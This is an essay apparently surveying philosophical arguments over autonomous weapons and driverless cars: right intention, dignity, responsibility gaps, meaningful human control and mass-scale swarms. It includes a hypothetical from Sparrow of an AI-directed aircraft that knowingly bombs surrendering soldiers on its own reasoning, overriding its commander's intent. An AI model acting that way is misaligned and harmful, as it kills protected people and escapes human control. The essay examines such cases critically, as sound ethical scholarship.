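People commonly think that reasons can change what an act is. In an example that Dombrovszki repeats from the paper, a man gives Mary flowers. He is being generous if he wants to cheer her up, but spiteful if he wants to make her boyfriend jealous. Just war theory, the tradition of thought about when and how people may fight, has long applied this idea to governments. A state must have a just cause and go to war because of it. Purves and colleagues extend the requirement to soldiers on the battlefield, citing Augustine, Aquinas and the modern philosophers Thomas Nagel and Peter Asaro.

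Purves and colleagues support their view mainly with the case of a sociopathic soldier. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he also sees no reason to avoid it. His country is defending itself against an invader, and he joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders. He kills many enemy soldiers and always obeys the rules of distinction and proportionality, though never for moral reasons. Purves and colleagues argue that if it would trouble us to send this man to war, it should also trouble us to send a machine that likewise doesn't act for moral reasons.

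Armies recruit some sociopaths because they are hard to screen out. Purves and colleagues regret this but distinguish it from a policy of sending large numbers of sociopaths to fight. An army that bought autonomous weapons would be adopting an equivalent policy.

The example is effective, but perhaps for the wrong reason. Most people would worry about what the sociopath might do without orders or after he came home. In the story he always obeys the rules, but readers may distrust him anyway. The worry about his coming home does not apply to a loitering munition. If much of our discomfort comes from distrust of the man, less of it carries over to the machine than Purves and colleagues suppose.

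A machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either, as two of the argument's three original proponents acknowledge in a later paper with Skerker. A soldier may shoot a legitimate target because he hates the man's race, which a machine would never do. Skerker and colleagues accept that if most soldiers kill from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour replacing them. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, uses this point to argue for the weapons, because soldiers do not necessarily act ideally. Whether the right-reasons argument favours people thus depends partly on why soldiers actually kill, although Purves and colleagues had hoped for an objection that did not rest on such facts.

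Dombrovszki disputes the first step. He holds that the traditional requirement of right intention applies to the politicians and commanders who take a country to war, and that only a special version of just war theory extends it to soldiers. Commanders carry the responsibility in a chain of command, so it may be enough for them to give orders with the right intention. He adds that armies want machines without moral feelings because such machines follow directions precisely, so he sees their likeness to a sociopath as an advantage.

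He is probably right about the tradition's core, but commanders do not make every decision that matters. An officer who orders a patrol to hold a road cannot decide in advance how to treat each person who walks down it. The soldiers decide that, and we care about their reasons. Purves and colleagues make a similar point about a police officer, whose intentions we judge even when she is carrying out official policy. Precise obedience is also a virtue only when the order is good. Armies expect soldiers to refuse an order to shoot prisoners, so they cannot want soldiers who consider only their orders.

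### Whether the argument spares cars

A driverless car has no beliefs or desires either, and it may have to choose between hitting one person and hitting another. Purves and colleagues respond that people build the cars for a peaceful purpose, to make traffic safer, and that lethal choices are not part of the cars' everyday work. They add that the cars will make such choices only rarely, while an autonomous weapon would make them continuously.

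Dombrovszki answers the second part by again leaving enemy soldiers out of the count. The difference between driverless cars and autonomous weapons then becomes small, although he admits that the weapons are still worse. But leaving those soldiers out assumes that nothing is wrong with a machine killing a legitimate target. Purves and colleagues deny this, so for them every decision to kill counts.

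A better reason to doubt the point about frequency is that it compares one car with one weapon. Suppose that ten million driverless cars each make one lethal choice in their lifetime. That is far more choices than an arsenal of a few thousand munitions could make, since each munition can explode only once. If each choice made without the right reasons is bad, the cars do worse in total. So the answer has to rest mainly on its first part, about purpose.

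Dombrovszki suspects that purpose is the real source of people's hostility to autonomous weapons, but he does not think it justifies the hostility. He argues that an army in a just war deploys them to protect innocent people and reach peace sooner with fewer losses, which are also good purposes. But Tim also wanted to end the war, and his case shows that a good final aim does not turn the killing that achieves it into a side effect. Tim killed civilians, and killing enemy soldiers may be justified, but it is still intentional killing, which no carmaker has to justify.

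If their answer fails and the argument also applies to driverless cars, Purves and colleagues are willing to accept that. They want any artificial intelligence that makes life-and-death decisions to meet "a high bar", and they think it plausible that no autonomous system could meet it.

They also do not claim that using autonomous weapons is always wrong. The lack of right reasons is a pro tanto reason against the weapons, meaning that it always counts but can be outweighed. They say this could happen if the weapons were significantly morally better than soldiers, for example because they made fewer mistakes. Someone can therefore accept the argument and still oppose a ban. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, opposes a ban for now, arguing that there are strong moral reasons to continue developing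 the weapons. It does not claim that using them would be right all things considered.

This concession brings Purves and colleagues closer to Arkin than their rhetoric suggests. Arkin would accept a robot that obeyed the law of war somewhat better than soldiers do. Purves and colleagues would demand a larger margin, though they do not say how large. With the blog's figures, a drop in wrongful targeting from 20% to 5% might be enough, but a drop to 19% presumably would not.

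### A landmine that can choose

An ordinary landmine explodes under whoever steps on it. Suppose engineers added sensors and software so that it let a child walk past and exploded only under enemy soldiers. Purves and colleagues accept the uncomfortable conclusion that this discerning mine faces a serious, though not necessarily decisive, objection that the ordinary mine does not. Their reason is that only the discerning mine chooses whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons. They add that the objection has to be weighed against the harm ordinary mines do to civilians, and that in this respect the new mine would be a moral improvement.

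The weighing may well produce the sensible answer, but it is still strange that the ability to spare a child should create a new objection to the mine. That ability brings the mine closer to doing what a good soldier would do, yet on this view it also makes the mine morally worse, in one way, than a simple pressure-plate mine.

The strangeness disappears if the objection concerns the people who use the weapon and not the quality of the machine's choice. With both the ordinary mine and the discerning one, nobody decides whether the particular man who treads on it should die. If that is what matters, the objection applies to both mines, and the discerning one is better.

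The ICRC's position fits this reading. Its ethical concerns apply to simple autonomous weapons as well as to those that use AI. It thinks that what the person who activates a weapon intends must be closely enough connected to what happens in the specific attack, and that it isn't enough for people to have developed, deployed and activated the weapon. This allows some autonomy if limits on targets, places and times keep the connection close.

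How much human choice an autonomous weapon removes depends on what it replaces. An army that replaces ordinary mines with ones that can distinguish between targets loses no human decision about individual victims, because nobody made one before. If it replaces a rifleman at a checkpoint with a sentry gun that chooses its own targets, it loses someone who could look at each approaching driver and decide whether to shoot. Both machines meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, but an argument about human choice should treat them differently.

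### Dignity and the person who is killed

Some critics say that the wrong lies in how the weapon treats its victim, and Sparrow makes this argument most carefully. He starts from Thomas Nagel's argument that even enemies in war owe one another a kind of respect. Nagel wrote that whatever someone does intentionally to another person must be aimed at that person "as a subject". A soldier who fires at an enemy because the man is a combatant acknowledges that he might have had a right not to be shot. When an autonomous weapon attacks, this relationship between two people seems to be missing, and in a sense no one has decided whether the target should live.

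Nagel's principle covers what people do to others intentionally, so it does not apply to most road deaths. When a driverless car hits a pedestrian, usually nobody has aimed it at him. The dignity argument therefore separates cars from weapons only as well as the distinction between intended and foreseen harm does.

Sparrow does not think the missing relationship settles the matter, because the machine may be only a tool. An officer who launches a cruise missile at map coordinates 1,000 kilometres away rarely knows whom he will kill. People who lay mines cannot know, since the victim is whoever comes by. If these people can still stand in the right relationship to their victims, perhaps the officer who launches an autonomous weapon can too. Sparrow notes that the comparison may also make us more uncomfortable about cruise missiles and mines. He adds that the more defenders of an autonomous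 weapon praise its ability to make complex decisions on its own, the harder it is for them to call it a mere tool.

Leveringhaus makes the same point by dividing the decision in two. Tam programs a weapon to kill enemy combatants, and the weapon picks one of the three it finds. Tam decides to kill, while the machine makes only the smaller choice among his targets. Leveringhaus doubts that this choice violates the dignity of the man who dies. When a soldier fires a mortar shell towards enemy positions, one man dies and another lives because of where each was standing. Much killing in war is this arbitrary, and we do not usually say that the mortar violated anyone's dignity.

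A critic might answer that the mortar crew, unlike a machine, at least know what it is to be alive and to risk death. Leveringhaus replies that in NATO's air war over Kosovo, pilots bombed coordinates from 15,000 feet without seeing anyone they hit. He doubts that they were thinking mainly about the value of human life. In his view, either all these ways of killing threaten dignity, which would be an argument for pacifism, or none of them does.

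A victim is just as dead whether a person or a machine kills him, and he may never have known which it was. This is a strong reply to the claim that his dignity depends on the difference. Skerker and colleagues add that the weapons we already call evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, cause gratuitous suffering, which an autonomous weapon need not do. Using an autonomous weapon that spared more civilians could even show more respect for people than ordinary bombing does.

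They nevertheless agree with Sparrow that something is wrong, and they explain it by an unspoken agreement between soldiers, which they call the "martial contract". People ordinarily have a right that others not try to kill them. By becoming soldiers, people on both sides give up part of that right, but only to other beings who can reason about morality and understand what a life is worth. A machine cannot understand what a life is worth because it has no projects of its own and no sense that it will die. A soldier cannot transfer his permission to kill to a machine, just as a surgeon cannot transfer her licence to her nephew. An army that uses autonomous weapons against soldiers therefore breaks the agreement.

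If this argument is right, it separates driverless cars from autonomous weapons, because road users have never agreed to let anyone aim at them. But the contract itself is doubtful. Skerker and colleagues model it on volunteers and set aside the harder case of conscripts, who have often made up most of an army. They also do not try to convince people who deny that soldiers on both sides of a war are morally equal. They present the contract mainly as an explanation of why many people find the weapons grotesque, and that explanation could be correct even if the feeling is a poor guide to whether the weapons are wrong.

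Leveringhaus's own argument is that a person who is entitled to kill can still decide not to. It doesn't depend on a contract or on any claim about the victim's rights. Like Arkin, he notes that soldiers have often not fired at the enemy, even under orders. A sniper who finds an enemy soldier shaving outside his tent may be entitled to kill him but may still choose not to shoot. The sniper has no duty to spare him, but pity is a good reason to do so. An autonomous weapon that has selected the same man as its target will fire, and people may be unable to change the decision once the weapon is on its way.

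This seems the most defensible form of the view. It does not depend on whether software could ever judge or have reasons, and it explains why the loss is greater when a machine replaces a sniper than when it replaces a mortar. It also does not apply to driverless cars, since a driver has no order to kill that she might refuse. Its weakness is that soldiers are not obliged to show mercy, so other benefits can outweigh the loss of it. Leveringhaus accepts this. He thinks autonomous weapons would have to save many lives for it to be legitimate to replace people with them, and he leaves it to their defenders to prove that they would.

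### What the public's aversion can prove

In his final argument, Sparrow makes public opinion part of the moral case. Some requirements of respect depend on custom. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no pain, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for him. Societies differ over what counts as mutilation. Sparrow thinks people already see killing by robot as expressing similar contempt, by treating human beings "like vermin". He cites a public opinion survey that found high levels of hostility to robots killing people. If he is right about what that hostility means, sending a robot to kill someone expresses disrespect even when an officer is responsible for the robot and it fires the same missile a pilot would.

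A person who tells a pollster that she opposes killer robots might do so because she expects them to malfunction, or because films have influenced her. Dombrovszki complains that newspapers illustrate articles on the subject with terrifying machines from science fiction. A respondent who fears malfunction is making a prediction about safety, which better evidence could change, and she may have no view about respect. To find out whether people object for reasons other than safety, a pollster would have to describe a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers and ask whether they still objected. Skerker and colleagues do not dismiss survey results, but they want them critically scrutinized before anyone treats them as decisive evidence that the weapons are evil in themselves.

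A poll that asks only about autonomous weapons cannot show whether people object to the machine or to the act itself. Someone who says it is wrong for a robot to bomb a village may think it equally wrong for a pilot. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo reports experiments in which researchers randomly assigned 5,904 people to judge actions by either a machine or a human. Because random assignment should make the two groups otherwise alike, a difference in their answers to the same scenario probably comes from who acted.

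The debate began with a contrast between fear of autonomous weapons and enthusiasm for driverless cars, which needs the same scrutiny. Purves and colleagues describe it as what "many of us" feel. Dombrovszki supports it with press coverage and the attitudes of philosophers, neither of which is a sample of the public. People could strongly dislike autonomous weapons and still be uneasy about getting into a car with no driver. They could also object to both for one reason, such as reluctance to let machines make any life-and-death decision. That would support the "high bar" of Purves and colleagues and count against a sharp line between the two machines. A poll can show where the public draws the line only if it asks comparable people the same question about each machine and separates a car's ordinary driving from the rare moment when it must choose whom to hit.

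Even a perfect survey would not fully settle the moral question. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" in 2019, but Leveringhaus warns that repugnance is an unreliable guide. People have felt disgust at harmless things and failed to feel it at serious wrongs. Whether autonomous weapons violate a right does not depend on how many people object to them.

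Sparrow's argument is the exception, since he thinks shared attitudes help determine what counts as respect. This weakens his argument, because attitudes change. Using autonomous weapons might stop expressing disrespect if people grew used to them, as they have grown used to cruise missiles. Sparrow admits that a case based on convention is weaker than critics of the weapons might like, but he considers it strong enough to support a treaty. He compares it with the campaigns against chemical weapons and cluster munitions, which also began while people still disagreed about whether those weapons were wrong.

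It is also unclear whose attitudes should count. Any insult is to the person the weapon attacks, whose customs may differ from those of the country that launches it. The public's feelings also have to be weighed against the lives at stake. If a reliable weapon would spare a village that a frightened platoon might shell, the disgust of people far away is a weak reason to send the platoon.

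## The view that someone must answer for what the machine does

Suppose an army does send a reliable autonomous weapon to spare the village, and the weapon destroys the village anyway. The survivors will want to know who is to blame. Some philosophers think the army should never have used the weapon if nobody could be to blame. They judge whether a machine should act on its own by whether someone can answer for what it does, so they could rule out a driverless car and allow an autonomous weapon.

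Answering for something takes more than paying for the damage. The person who answers for it can explain what she was trying to do, and others may fairly resent or punish her if she did wrong.

### Machines that learn on the job

People already have workable rules for deciding who is responsible for what an ordinary machine does. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), explains them with a candle. Someone who burns down her house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. In both cases, responsibility falls on whoever had control, which for Matthias means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among several actions. The maker of a machine passes control to the user through an operating manual that describes what the machine will do.

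Sometimes nobody has enough control over a machine to be responsible for what it does. In Matthias's example, a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias thinks that nobody is responsible for the loss and that society shares the cost, as it does through taxes and insurance. Accidents for which nobody is responsible therefore already happen, but he expects machines that learn to make them much more common.

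Matthias imagines a lift system in an office tower that studies the building's traffic and adjusts itself. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since they left the factory. Nor could it have removed such errors beforehand, since the system learns by trial and error. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child. The manufacturer never taught it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, because nobody had enough control over the robot to be fairly blamed. He doubts that society will give up such machines, so he wants people to find a moral and legal way to deal with the gap.

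These examples are less puzzling than they look. The maker of the robot pet cannot know which child the toy will hit, but it can know that a toy that changes its own gait will sometimes hit children. Matthias answers a similar point by saying that a statistical forecast cannot rule out a particular error. That is true, but people are often responsible for risks without knowing who the victim will be, as when a builder leaves a well uncovered and someone falls in.

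His argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while people use them. A taxi company can instead train and test its software in advance and leave each version unchanged until the next update. Its engineers may still be unable to explain why the network classified a cyclist as a shadow, but they can measure how often it makes that mistake, and someone decides whether the error rate is low enough for public roads.

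### A war crime with no criminal

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) used the gap to argue against autonomous weapons. His premise is that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks an army owes its enemies at least this much, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Responsibility also matters for a practical reason. If courts could not identify the people responsible for war crimes, they could not prosecute them, and armies would have less reason to obey the law.

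Sparrow then imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It knows they want to surrender but bombs them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or because the sight will frighten other troops. A pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be charged here and rules out each candidate.

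The programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a weapon that learns from experience may make choices they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander seems a better candidate because she sent the aircraft. But if it really chooses its own targets, her orders influence its actions without determining them, and she would be punished for a decision she did not make. Sparrow agrees that commanders can be held responsible for what simpler weapons do. An artillery officer, for example, accepts that some shells will land off target, and we hold him responsible when they do.

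The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow thinks punishment must make the guilty party suffer in such a way that we would feel we had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Taking away a robot's wages or scrapping it would not meet that condition. And if a robot could suffer like a person, losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, so the army would gain nothing by sending it in a soldier's place.

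Armies could avoid the problem by having a person approve every shot, but Sparrow doubts that they would keep doing so. Battles are getting faster, an enemy can jam the radio link, and a force that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. An army could also declare the commander responsible, but it would then meet its duty to the enemy by risking an injustice to its own officer.

Sparrow's story depends on a machine quite unlike the weapons described so far. The aircraft understands surrender and has motives for ignoring it. If a loitering munition hit the same column, it would be because its software had no category for surrender, and we could ask who sent it to a place where soldiers might surrender. Sparrow himself says existing autonomous weapons are like other long-range weapons that can go astray. Dombrovszki adds that armies are not trying to build machines with general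 intelligence.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the journal that published Sparrow's paper, contends that his argument presupposes something incoherent. It does sound odd that a machine could be autonomous enough to excuse its commander but not enough to be guilty itself. Sparrow answers that child soldiers are already in this position. They make real choices that their commanders do not fully control, yet they are too young to be fully responsible for those choices.

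The comparison with child soldiers is good, but it supports a different conclusion. We still blame the adults when a child pulls the trigger. International law treats recruiting young children to fight as a war crime, whatever the children then do. By the same reasoning, an officer could be guilty of sending a weapon that nobody could control, even if she did not choose its victims.

Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, argues that the people behind an AI weapon always remain responsible for what it does, because its program limits its actions however much it learns. In his view, complicated software only creates the illusion that they are not responsible. He still opposes the weapons, because those people would be blamed for actions that they could not control or reasonably predict. He and Sparrow disagree about who is responsible, but both worry that an officer would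 be blamed for such actions.

### Two conditions for meaningful control

If the problem is a lack of control, engineers and armies might design systems so that someone always has enough of it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions that any such system must meet. They developed the conditions for weapons but also began to apply them to driverless cars.

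Some people who hold this view borrow from a theory of free will on which people have the control needed for responsibility if they act on their own reasoning and could have changed course for a moral reason. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) illustrates this kind of control with two archers. The expert senses the wind and shoots during a lull. The novice wants to hit the target just as much but shoots rashly and cannot guide the arrow there, so he lacks control.

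The first condition, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The second, "tracing", requires that what the system does can always be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or use who properly understands the system and her own responsibility for it.

Suppose a driverless taxi hits and kills a man who steps out from behind a parked bus at dusk. Its designers had a moral reason to protect pedestrians, even if that made rides longer. The taxi tracks that reason if it slows down beside the bus in case somebody steps out, and brakes as soon as somebody does. It might still hit him if he stepped out too close for it to stop, and his death would then be an accident involving a system under proper control. The taxi fails the condition if its cameras cannot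 pick out people in poor light, or if the designers made it less cautious to give passengers a smoother ride.

Whether the collision can be traced to a person depends on how the company made its decisions. If the head of safety studied how well the taxi sees at dusk and approved evening service, the collision traces back to her, whether or not her decision was reasonable. But if six departments each approved one component and no one learned how the whole car behaved at dusk, the company fails the tracing condition, even if the taxi drove as well as any car could have.

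Suppose an officer launches a loitering munition into a valley to destroy truck-mounted rocket launchers, and it hits a bus. Her moral reasons include sparing civilians, but a munition that attacks any long vehicle with a hot engine does not respond to that reason. Better software might reliably tell buses from launchers, or she could restrict the munition to a road that civilians cannot reach during its flight. The conditions apply to the whole system, including the people in it, so a crude weapon used under tight limits can meet them even when a more sophisticated one used under loose limits does not.

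Responsibility for the strike depends on who knew that the software confuses buses with launchers. If the officer knew and launched the weapon over a busy road anyway, she must answer for the deaths. If people at the manufacturer hid the problem, they must answer for them. If the officer had been given only an average accuracy figure, she understood too little to answer for the strike, and whoever gave her the weapon without proper training must answer instead.

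Autonomy can sometimes improve tracking. Devitt describes a child who walks into a building after someone has fired at it. With most weapons in history, people have accepted such a death as terrible but not immoral, because nobody could call the shot back. A projectile that detected the child and aborted would do what the person who fired it presumably wanted, without anyone approving the change. But Devitt also reports that advocates of a ban argue that autonomous weapons cannot track what the law of war requires, including distinction and proportionality, and cannot adapt when the moral situation changes.

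*Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study of physicians, observes that applying the tracking condition means settling whose moral reasons the system should respond to, and which ones. A passenger who is late for a flight and a pedestrian crossing the road want different things from the same driverless taxi, and traffic law settles much of this conflict. In war, the commander's own reasons may be the problem. If he orders a strike on a bus full of civilians and the munition carries it out, it is clear that he should stand trial for the deaths, but that does not protect the passengers.

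### Control before and during use

The taxi or the munition can meet both conditions without anyone steering it at the moment of impact. Firlej and Taeihagh explain this by distinguishing two kinds of control. Direct control concerns how far the machine depends on a person, for example whether an operator can override its decisions. Indirect control concerns how far people can trust the machine to perform as it should, which they establish largely through its design and testing.

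The Pentagon's insistence on human judgment is closer than it looks to the transport department's willingness to do without a driver, because much of what the Pentagon requires is indirect control. Its 2012 directive calls for rigorous checks of hardware and software, realistic tests, and training for the weapon's operators. It calls for direct control when a weapon cannot complete an attack as its operators intended. The weapon must then either break off the attack or ask an operator what to do.

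For driverless cars, direct human control remained mainly in the states, some of which mentioned safety drivers in their laws. So the two departments differ over whether a person must exercise judgment, but neither thinks a person must guide the machine continuously. Firlej and Taeihagh used only public documents issued between 2012 and 2018. They note that the military's rules of engagement, which may specify more of what operators must do, are partly secret.

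Responsibility ought to follow the kind of control that people really have. If a car's safety depends on its tests, the people who run the tests and approve the car should answer for it. Putting an operator nearby can obscure who has that control. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* reports that critics consider merely having an operator "in the kill chain" far too loose a requirement, since she may have little time and an incomplete picture of the situation. She can still become the obvious person to charge. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and brought no criminal charges against Uber.

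### Naming someone before the crash

Dombrovszki thinks the responsibility gap arises for driverless cars as well as for autonomous weapons. A driverless car will sometimes kill somebody, and its programmers may be no easier to blame than a weapon's. They work in teams, and few of them understand the whole program. A company might even sell its car software to a project that installs it in an infantry fighting vehicle, without the programmers ever finding out. Yet he says scholars treat the gap as a problem to solve when they discuss cars and usually as a reason for a ban when they discuss weapons, a double standard he calls untenable.

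He is right that both driverless cars and autonomous weapons can leave a gap in responsibility, but people may not be able to close it equally well in both cases. If the remedies for crashes don't work in war, it is reasonable to be more optimistic about cars than about weapons.

As a remedy, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, whose 2015 paper on crashes Dombrovszki cites, propose that all users of driverless cars share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance. They worry that making manufacturers pay for every crash could discourage them from building cars that would save lives, and they think it unfair to blame a passenger who could not have prevented the crash. They would charge all users because each one exposes other people to a small risk, and luck determines whose car hits someone. The proposal is much like what Matthias says society does about the lost rover, and it compensates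 the victim without blaming anyone. Its weakness is that carmakers would have less reason to prevent crashes, unless the charge were higher for more dangerous cars.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for how a car drives itself before the government authorises the car to do so. A person in the driving seat is then generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The Act also requires ministers to set out safety principles aimed at making the cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a stricter standard than the average driver.

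The regulator can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation. It is a crime for the company to withhold safety information or give false information, and the penalties are heavier if somebody dies. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the insurer generally compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so an injured pedestrian doesn't have to find the engineer whose code failed.

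Even under the Act, there may be nobody morally to blame if the company did everything it should have and a man still died. The same is true when a well-maintained tyre bursts or a healthy driver has her first heart attack at the wheel, and people don't consider human-driven cars unacceptable for that reason.

### Commanders who answer in advance

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander is guilty if she knew or should have known that her subordinates were committing crimes and failed to do what she reasonably could to prevent or punish them. The doctrine does not fit Sparrow's case, because it assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime, and a munition cannot commit one. A court would have to judge the commander on her own decision to launch. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an officer who was merely careless about the bus might be disciplined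 but not convicted of a war crime.

Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the chain of command can solve Sparrow's problem, because a military hierarchy distributes responsibility among its members. The general who approved the munition, the planner who set its search area and the officer who launched it could each answer for a part of what happened. Many real mistakes do result from several people's decisions. The danger is that an army could divide the blame so finely that nobody faced any serious consequence.

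In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest instead that one person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous robots do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. A general with her career and freedom at stake would have good reason to examine the weapon closely. She would also have a weaker complaint of unfairness than Sparrow's officer, since she agreed to the arrangement. But agreeing to take the blame does not make someone guilty. A man who volunteers to go to prison for his brother's robbery is still the wrong person to punish, and so is the general if she had no control over what happened.

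Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, consider the responsibility gap especially worrying where AI uses physical force against an enemy, because so much is at stake. In a separate paper, they use the term "moral gambit" for deploying an unpredictable weapon, hoping that nothing goes wrong, and accepting the blame if it does. They think taking responsibility in advance like this is permissible with non-lethal autonomous weapons but not with lethal ones, the case where Champagne and Tonkens most need it.

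More recent proposals try to give the commander something definite to answer for. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) models her proposal on the advance care directive, in which a patient records what doctors should do if she can no longer decide for herself. A commander would sign an "advance control directive" stating what an autonomous system may do in situations too fast or too slow for people to follow. Before signing, she would work with the system in training and simulation. Engineers could slow down a cyber defence that reacts faster than people can think, so that she could examine each of its choices, and speed up a long, uneventful undersea patrol so that she would not lose concentration.

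Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, also want to replace "control" with "command", because they think "control" suggests micromanaging a machine with little autonomy. Western armies already favour mission command, in which a commander explains what she wants to achieve and how much risk she will accept, then trusts her subordinates to decide how to do it.

Both proposals move responsibility to the planning stage, when people have time to think. But mission command relies on subordinates who answer for their own choices, which machines cannot do. If a colonel orders a lieutenant to hold a bridge and the lieutenant shoots his prisoners, the lieutenant goes on trial. The colonel can therefore keep her order brief. A munition takes over none of her responsibility, so her instructions to it must be much more exact. Hepworth and colleagues themselves judge that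 several principles of mission command apply to machines only in some contexts.

Devitt's directive depends on autonomous systems being predictable enough to satisfy ethics and law, a question she leaves open. A commander can fairly answer for a weapon if she can predict what it will do in the conditions she has set, but otherwise the directive, though more detailed, is still a blank cheque.

### When compensation is enough

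When a taxi company pays the family of the man its car killed, the money replaces some of their lost income. If the company also explains what happened and corrects the fault, and nobody there was reckless, the family may have little more to demand. Nobody meant to kill him, he probably relied on cars himself, and his family can sue the company in their own country.

Sparrow's surrendering soldiers are a different case, because if a government could settle their deaths with a payment, a rich army could decide that killing prisoners was worth the price. A trial establishes publicly that the soldiers had a right to live, and it gives other officers a reason to refuse to kill prisoners. The soldiers' relatives are also in a much weaker position than the pedestrian's, because the army probably holds most of the evidence and they may have no practical way to sue it.

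But not every wrongful death in war is a crime. The officer who used the munition that hit the bus may have been careful but very unlucky. People make such mistakes too, and often nobody is tried for them. The United States eventually compensated families of passengers on the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down, but it didn't admit legal liability, and none of the crew went on trial for the deaths. Since deaths in war already go unpunished, the particular danger of autonomous weapons is that an act that would be a crime if a soldier did it might count only as a malfunction.

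Compensation is not always enough on the road either. If a company's managers know that its taxis cannot detect pedestrians at dusk and send them out anyway, the managers should be prosecuted, however much the company pays the victims' families. Both on the road and in war, punishment is called for when somebody has done wrong, and war gives people more opportunities and stronger motives to do so.

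Governments could narrow the responsibility gap for autonomous weapons by making it a crime to launch one recklessly, regardless of what it hits. An officer who sent a munition over a busy road without knowing whether it could recognise a bus would stand trial for launching it, a decision she controlled.

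## The view that autonomous weapons are dangerous because they multiply and interact

A law against reckless launches would deal with one officer and one munition, but many of the AI researchers who oppose autonomous weapons worry more about what happens when there are millions of them. They think a world full of these weapons could be a disaster even if each one were accurate and lawful and had an officer who answered for it.

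The best-known statement of this view is an open letter that AI and robotics researchers presented at a conference in Buenos Aires in July 2015. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, hosts the letter. The signatories covered the usual arguments about casualties in one sentence and said the key question was whether to start a global arms race in AI or prevent one. They expected that if any major power pushed ahead, the others would follow, until autonomous weapons became "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Because these weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, would not need rare materials, the signatories expected armies to mass-produce them and terrorists, dictators and warlords to get hold of them soon. They wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

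Toby Walsh, a computer scientist who helped publish the letter, welcomes driverless cars. Walsh (2015), in *Why we should ban killer robots*, cites a prediction that they will save 30,000 lives a year on American roads, nearly as many as were being lost at the time. He accepts that autonomous weapons use much the same technology. He also supports armies using robots to clear minefields. He supports ships carrying the Phalanx because a supersonic missile arrives too fast for a person to be consulted.

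*Regulating the Third Revolution in Warfare*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, objects to the scale at which armies could use offensive autonomous weapons. It points out that one programmer could command thousands of them, and that this would "industrialise warfare". Driverless cars would mostly replace human drivers, so if each car is safer than a driver, more cars mean fewer deaths. This reasoning doesn't carry over to weapons, because an army could add a million of them without replacing any soldiers.

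### One person and a million weapons

In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) takes the argument from numbers furthest. He imagines a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. A shipping container could hold a million of them, and one person could launch them all because they don't need individual supervision. A million riflemen would need officers and food, and many might refuse to massacre a city. Russell told Crowder (2017) that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want".

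Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018), in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*, object that autonomy has no direct relation to firepower. They would compare autonomous weapons with the bow or the musket, which put more distance between a soldier and his target, rather than with the atomic bomb. They are right about firepower. Russell's container holds only three tonnes of explosive, about as much as seven of the US Air Force's 2,000-pound bombs. But his scenario doesn't need more, because each small charge would find its own victim. Russell adds that a swarm could be used to kill only males aged 12 to 60, or only members of one ethnic group, and leave buildings standing.

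Ganascia and colleagues doubt that a machine could pick out people by origin or religion better than existing weapons can. They also doubt that people who fight dirty wars care much about precision. The second point on balance supports Russell, since a killer who doesn't mind mistakes can use a cruder machine. Russell thinks a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough for an army, which can send three. If their failures were independent, at least one of the three would work 99.2% of the time. But copies of the same software tend to fail together, so if the first drone mistakes a farmer for a soldier, the other two probably will too.

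Russell himself calls the container scenario speculative. Companies already fly displays of more than 3,000 coordinated quadcopters, but those aircraft don't have to find a particular person or get past walls, nets and jamming. A gang killing dozens of people with autonomous armed drones seems a much nearer prospect than one person killing a million.

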